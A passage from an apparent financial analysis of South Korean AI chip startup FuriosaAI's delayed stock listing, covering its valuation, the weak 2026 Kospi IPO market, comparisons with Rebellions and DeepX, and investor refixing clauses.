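DeepX is further from listing. It wants to increase its sales and break even before it considers one, according to 박, and the Electronic Times editorial gives its target as 2027 or 2028. So the company valued at by far the lowest multiple of revenue is going first, while the two valued at more than 600 times their sales are waiting, as one would expect if their owners worry that public investors won't accept the private valuations.

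Rebellions' listing will affect FuriosaAI's more than anything else on the exchange, because bankers pricing FuriosaAI will want to compare it with another South Korean inference chip company. If Rebellions' shares do well, investors who missed them may be keen to buy FuriosaAI's. If they do badly, FuriosaAI will have avoided the same mistake, but it will have to explain why it deserves a better price while backed by a state fund that has lost money on both companies.

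Rebellions' offering will also test whether the market can absorb a listing this large. 심 reported that only one ordinary company had joined Kospi in 2026 by the middle of October, compared with seven in 2025 and ten in 2024. That company, the online lender K Bank, raised 498 billion won when it listed in March, less than a quarter of what new Kospi companies raised in 2025. Several other large candidates have delayed their plans or moved them into 2027.

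If FuriosaAI sold 20% of its shares at the Series D valuation, it would need to raise 760 billion won. That is 1.5 times what all ordinary Kospi IPOs raised in the first nine and a half months of 2026, but only about a third of the 2025 total. 심 doesn't blame the low 2026 figure only on a lack of investors, and a long pause in listings can make investors eager for new ones. But the newspaper warns in its introduction to the series that promises of growth are no longer enough, and that investors now closely examine a company's technology and finances.

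Kosdaq was busier, with smaller companies listing there. Lablup, a software company that tested RNGD with FuriosaAI, was due to list on November 3, according to *래블업 "AI 인프라 풀스택 기술로 글로벌 시장 공략"* (조, 2026). Lablup works with many kinds of chip, so its share price would be a poor guide to what investors think of FuriosaAI.

### What a fall in chip shares would do

Investors were already growing more cautious about AI in July 2026. The Electronic Times editorial described fears of a second AI crisis spreading from the New York stock market, after earlier talk of a bubble. According to the editorial, investors also wanted stronger evidence that big technology companies would profit from their capital spending.

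FuriosaAI had set the price of its new shares by then and didn't change it before the round closed. Investors who paid in late October may have been very confident in the company, or they may have signed contracts in the summer that they couldn't easily get out of.

If listed chip companies lost a quarter of their value and FuriosaAI's business, excluding the new cash, also lost a quarter, the company would be worth about 3.1 trillion won instead of 3.8 trillion. A startup's value could fall much further than that of a large, profitable chip maker. If FuriosaAI were listed, its share price would show the loss at once, but while private it wouldn't need a new price until it next sold shares.

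A lower price would hurt the founders in particular. Preferred shares in South Korean startups often come with a refixing clause, which gives the investor more ordinary shares if the company lists below the price the investor paid. Suppose an investor bought 100 preferred shares at 1.7 million won each and FuriosaAI listed at 850,000 won. With full protection, the investor would receive 200 ordinary shares and lose nothing at the listing price, while shareholders without the clause would own a smaller part of a company that was worth less. The public notices contain no such clause, but investors may have one in their private contracts. If they do, the founders have a strong reason to wait until they are confident of listing above the Series D price.

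### Patience or an unaffordable price?

The optimistic explanation is that FuriosaAI can get a better price by waiting. A finance-industry source told 박 that chip companies would get higher valuations if they waited to list until investors could see growing sales or a break-even. The Electronic Times editorial agrees, calling the pause a strategic step before a bigger leap. In a statement Dina quotes, John Yetimoglu of Infinitum, the largest foreign investor in the round, said few companies had shown they could take an advanced AI chip from design to volume production. FuriosaAI has now done that, but it still has to prove it can sell the chips. A year or two of sales would give investors that evidence.

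Cerebras showed how well waiting to list can work. It withdrew its planned IPO in October 2025, and by January 2026 it was seeking money at a valuation of $22 billion (BusinessWorld, 2026), nearly three times that of its last private round. But investors grew more enthusiastic about inference chips during those months, partly because of Nvidia's deal with Groq, and FuriosaAI can't count on that happening again while it waits.

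The less flattering explanation is that public investors wouldn't pay 3.8 trillion won for FuriosaAI today. The editorial supports the companies' decision but comes close to saying this. It warns that a hasty listing could destroy even the value that private investors had accepted, and that investors had begun to demand proof of cost efficiency from AI. It cites the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose low cost had unsettled them. That demand could help FuriosaAI, which sells efficiency, but the company would have to show customers' savings in its sales figures.

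In both explanations, FuriosaAI is waiting because its sales are too small for its valuation, but they differ on whether sales will catch up. The second seems to explain the timing better, because all three South Korean startups slowed down together and the two with the highest multiples are waiting longest. If FuriosaAI could get the same price from public investors, it would have little reason to wait, since a listing would also raise money for Gen 3. The Series D, half of it from the state, lets FuriosaAI put off the listing for about two years.

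Waiting is also risky. By late 2028, more than four years will have passed since the first RNGD samples, and customers will be comparing the chip with Nvidia GPUs that aren't out today. Gen 3 may not reach mass production until 2029. FuriosaAI could then be listing with an aging chip whose sales have peaked and a forecast for a new one that nobody has bought. To avoid that, it could list earlier, based on good results in 2027, or raise more money from private investors and wait until Gen 3 has customers.
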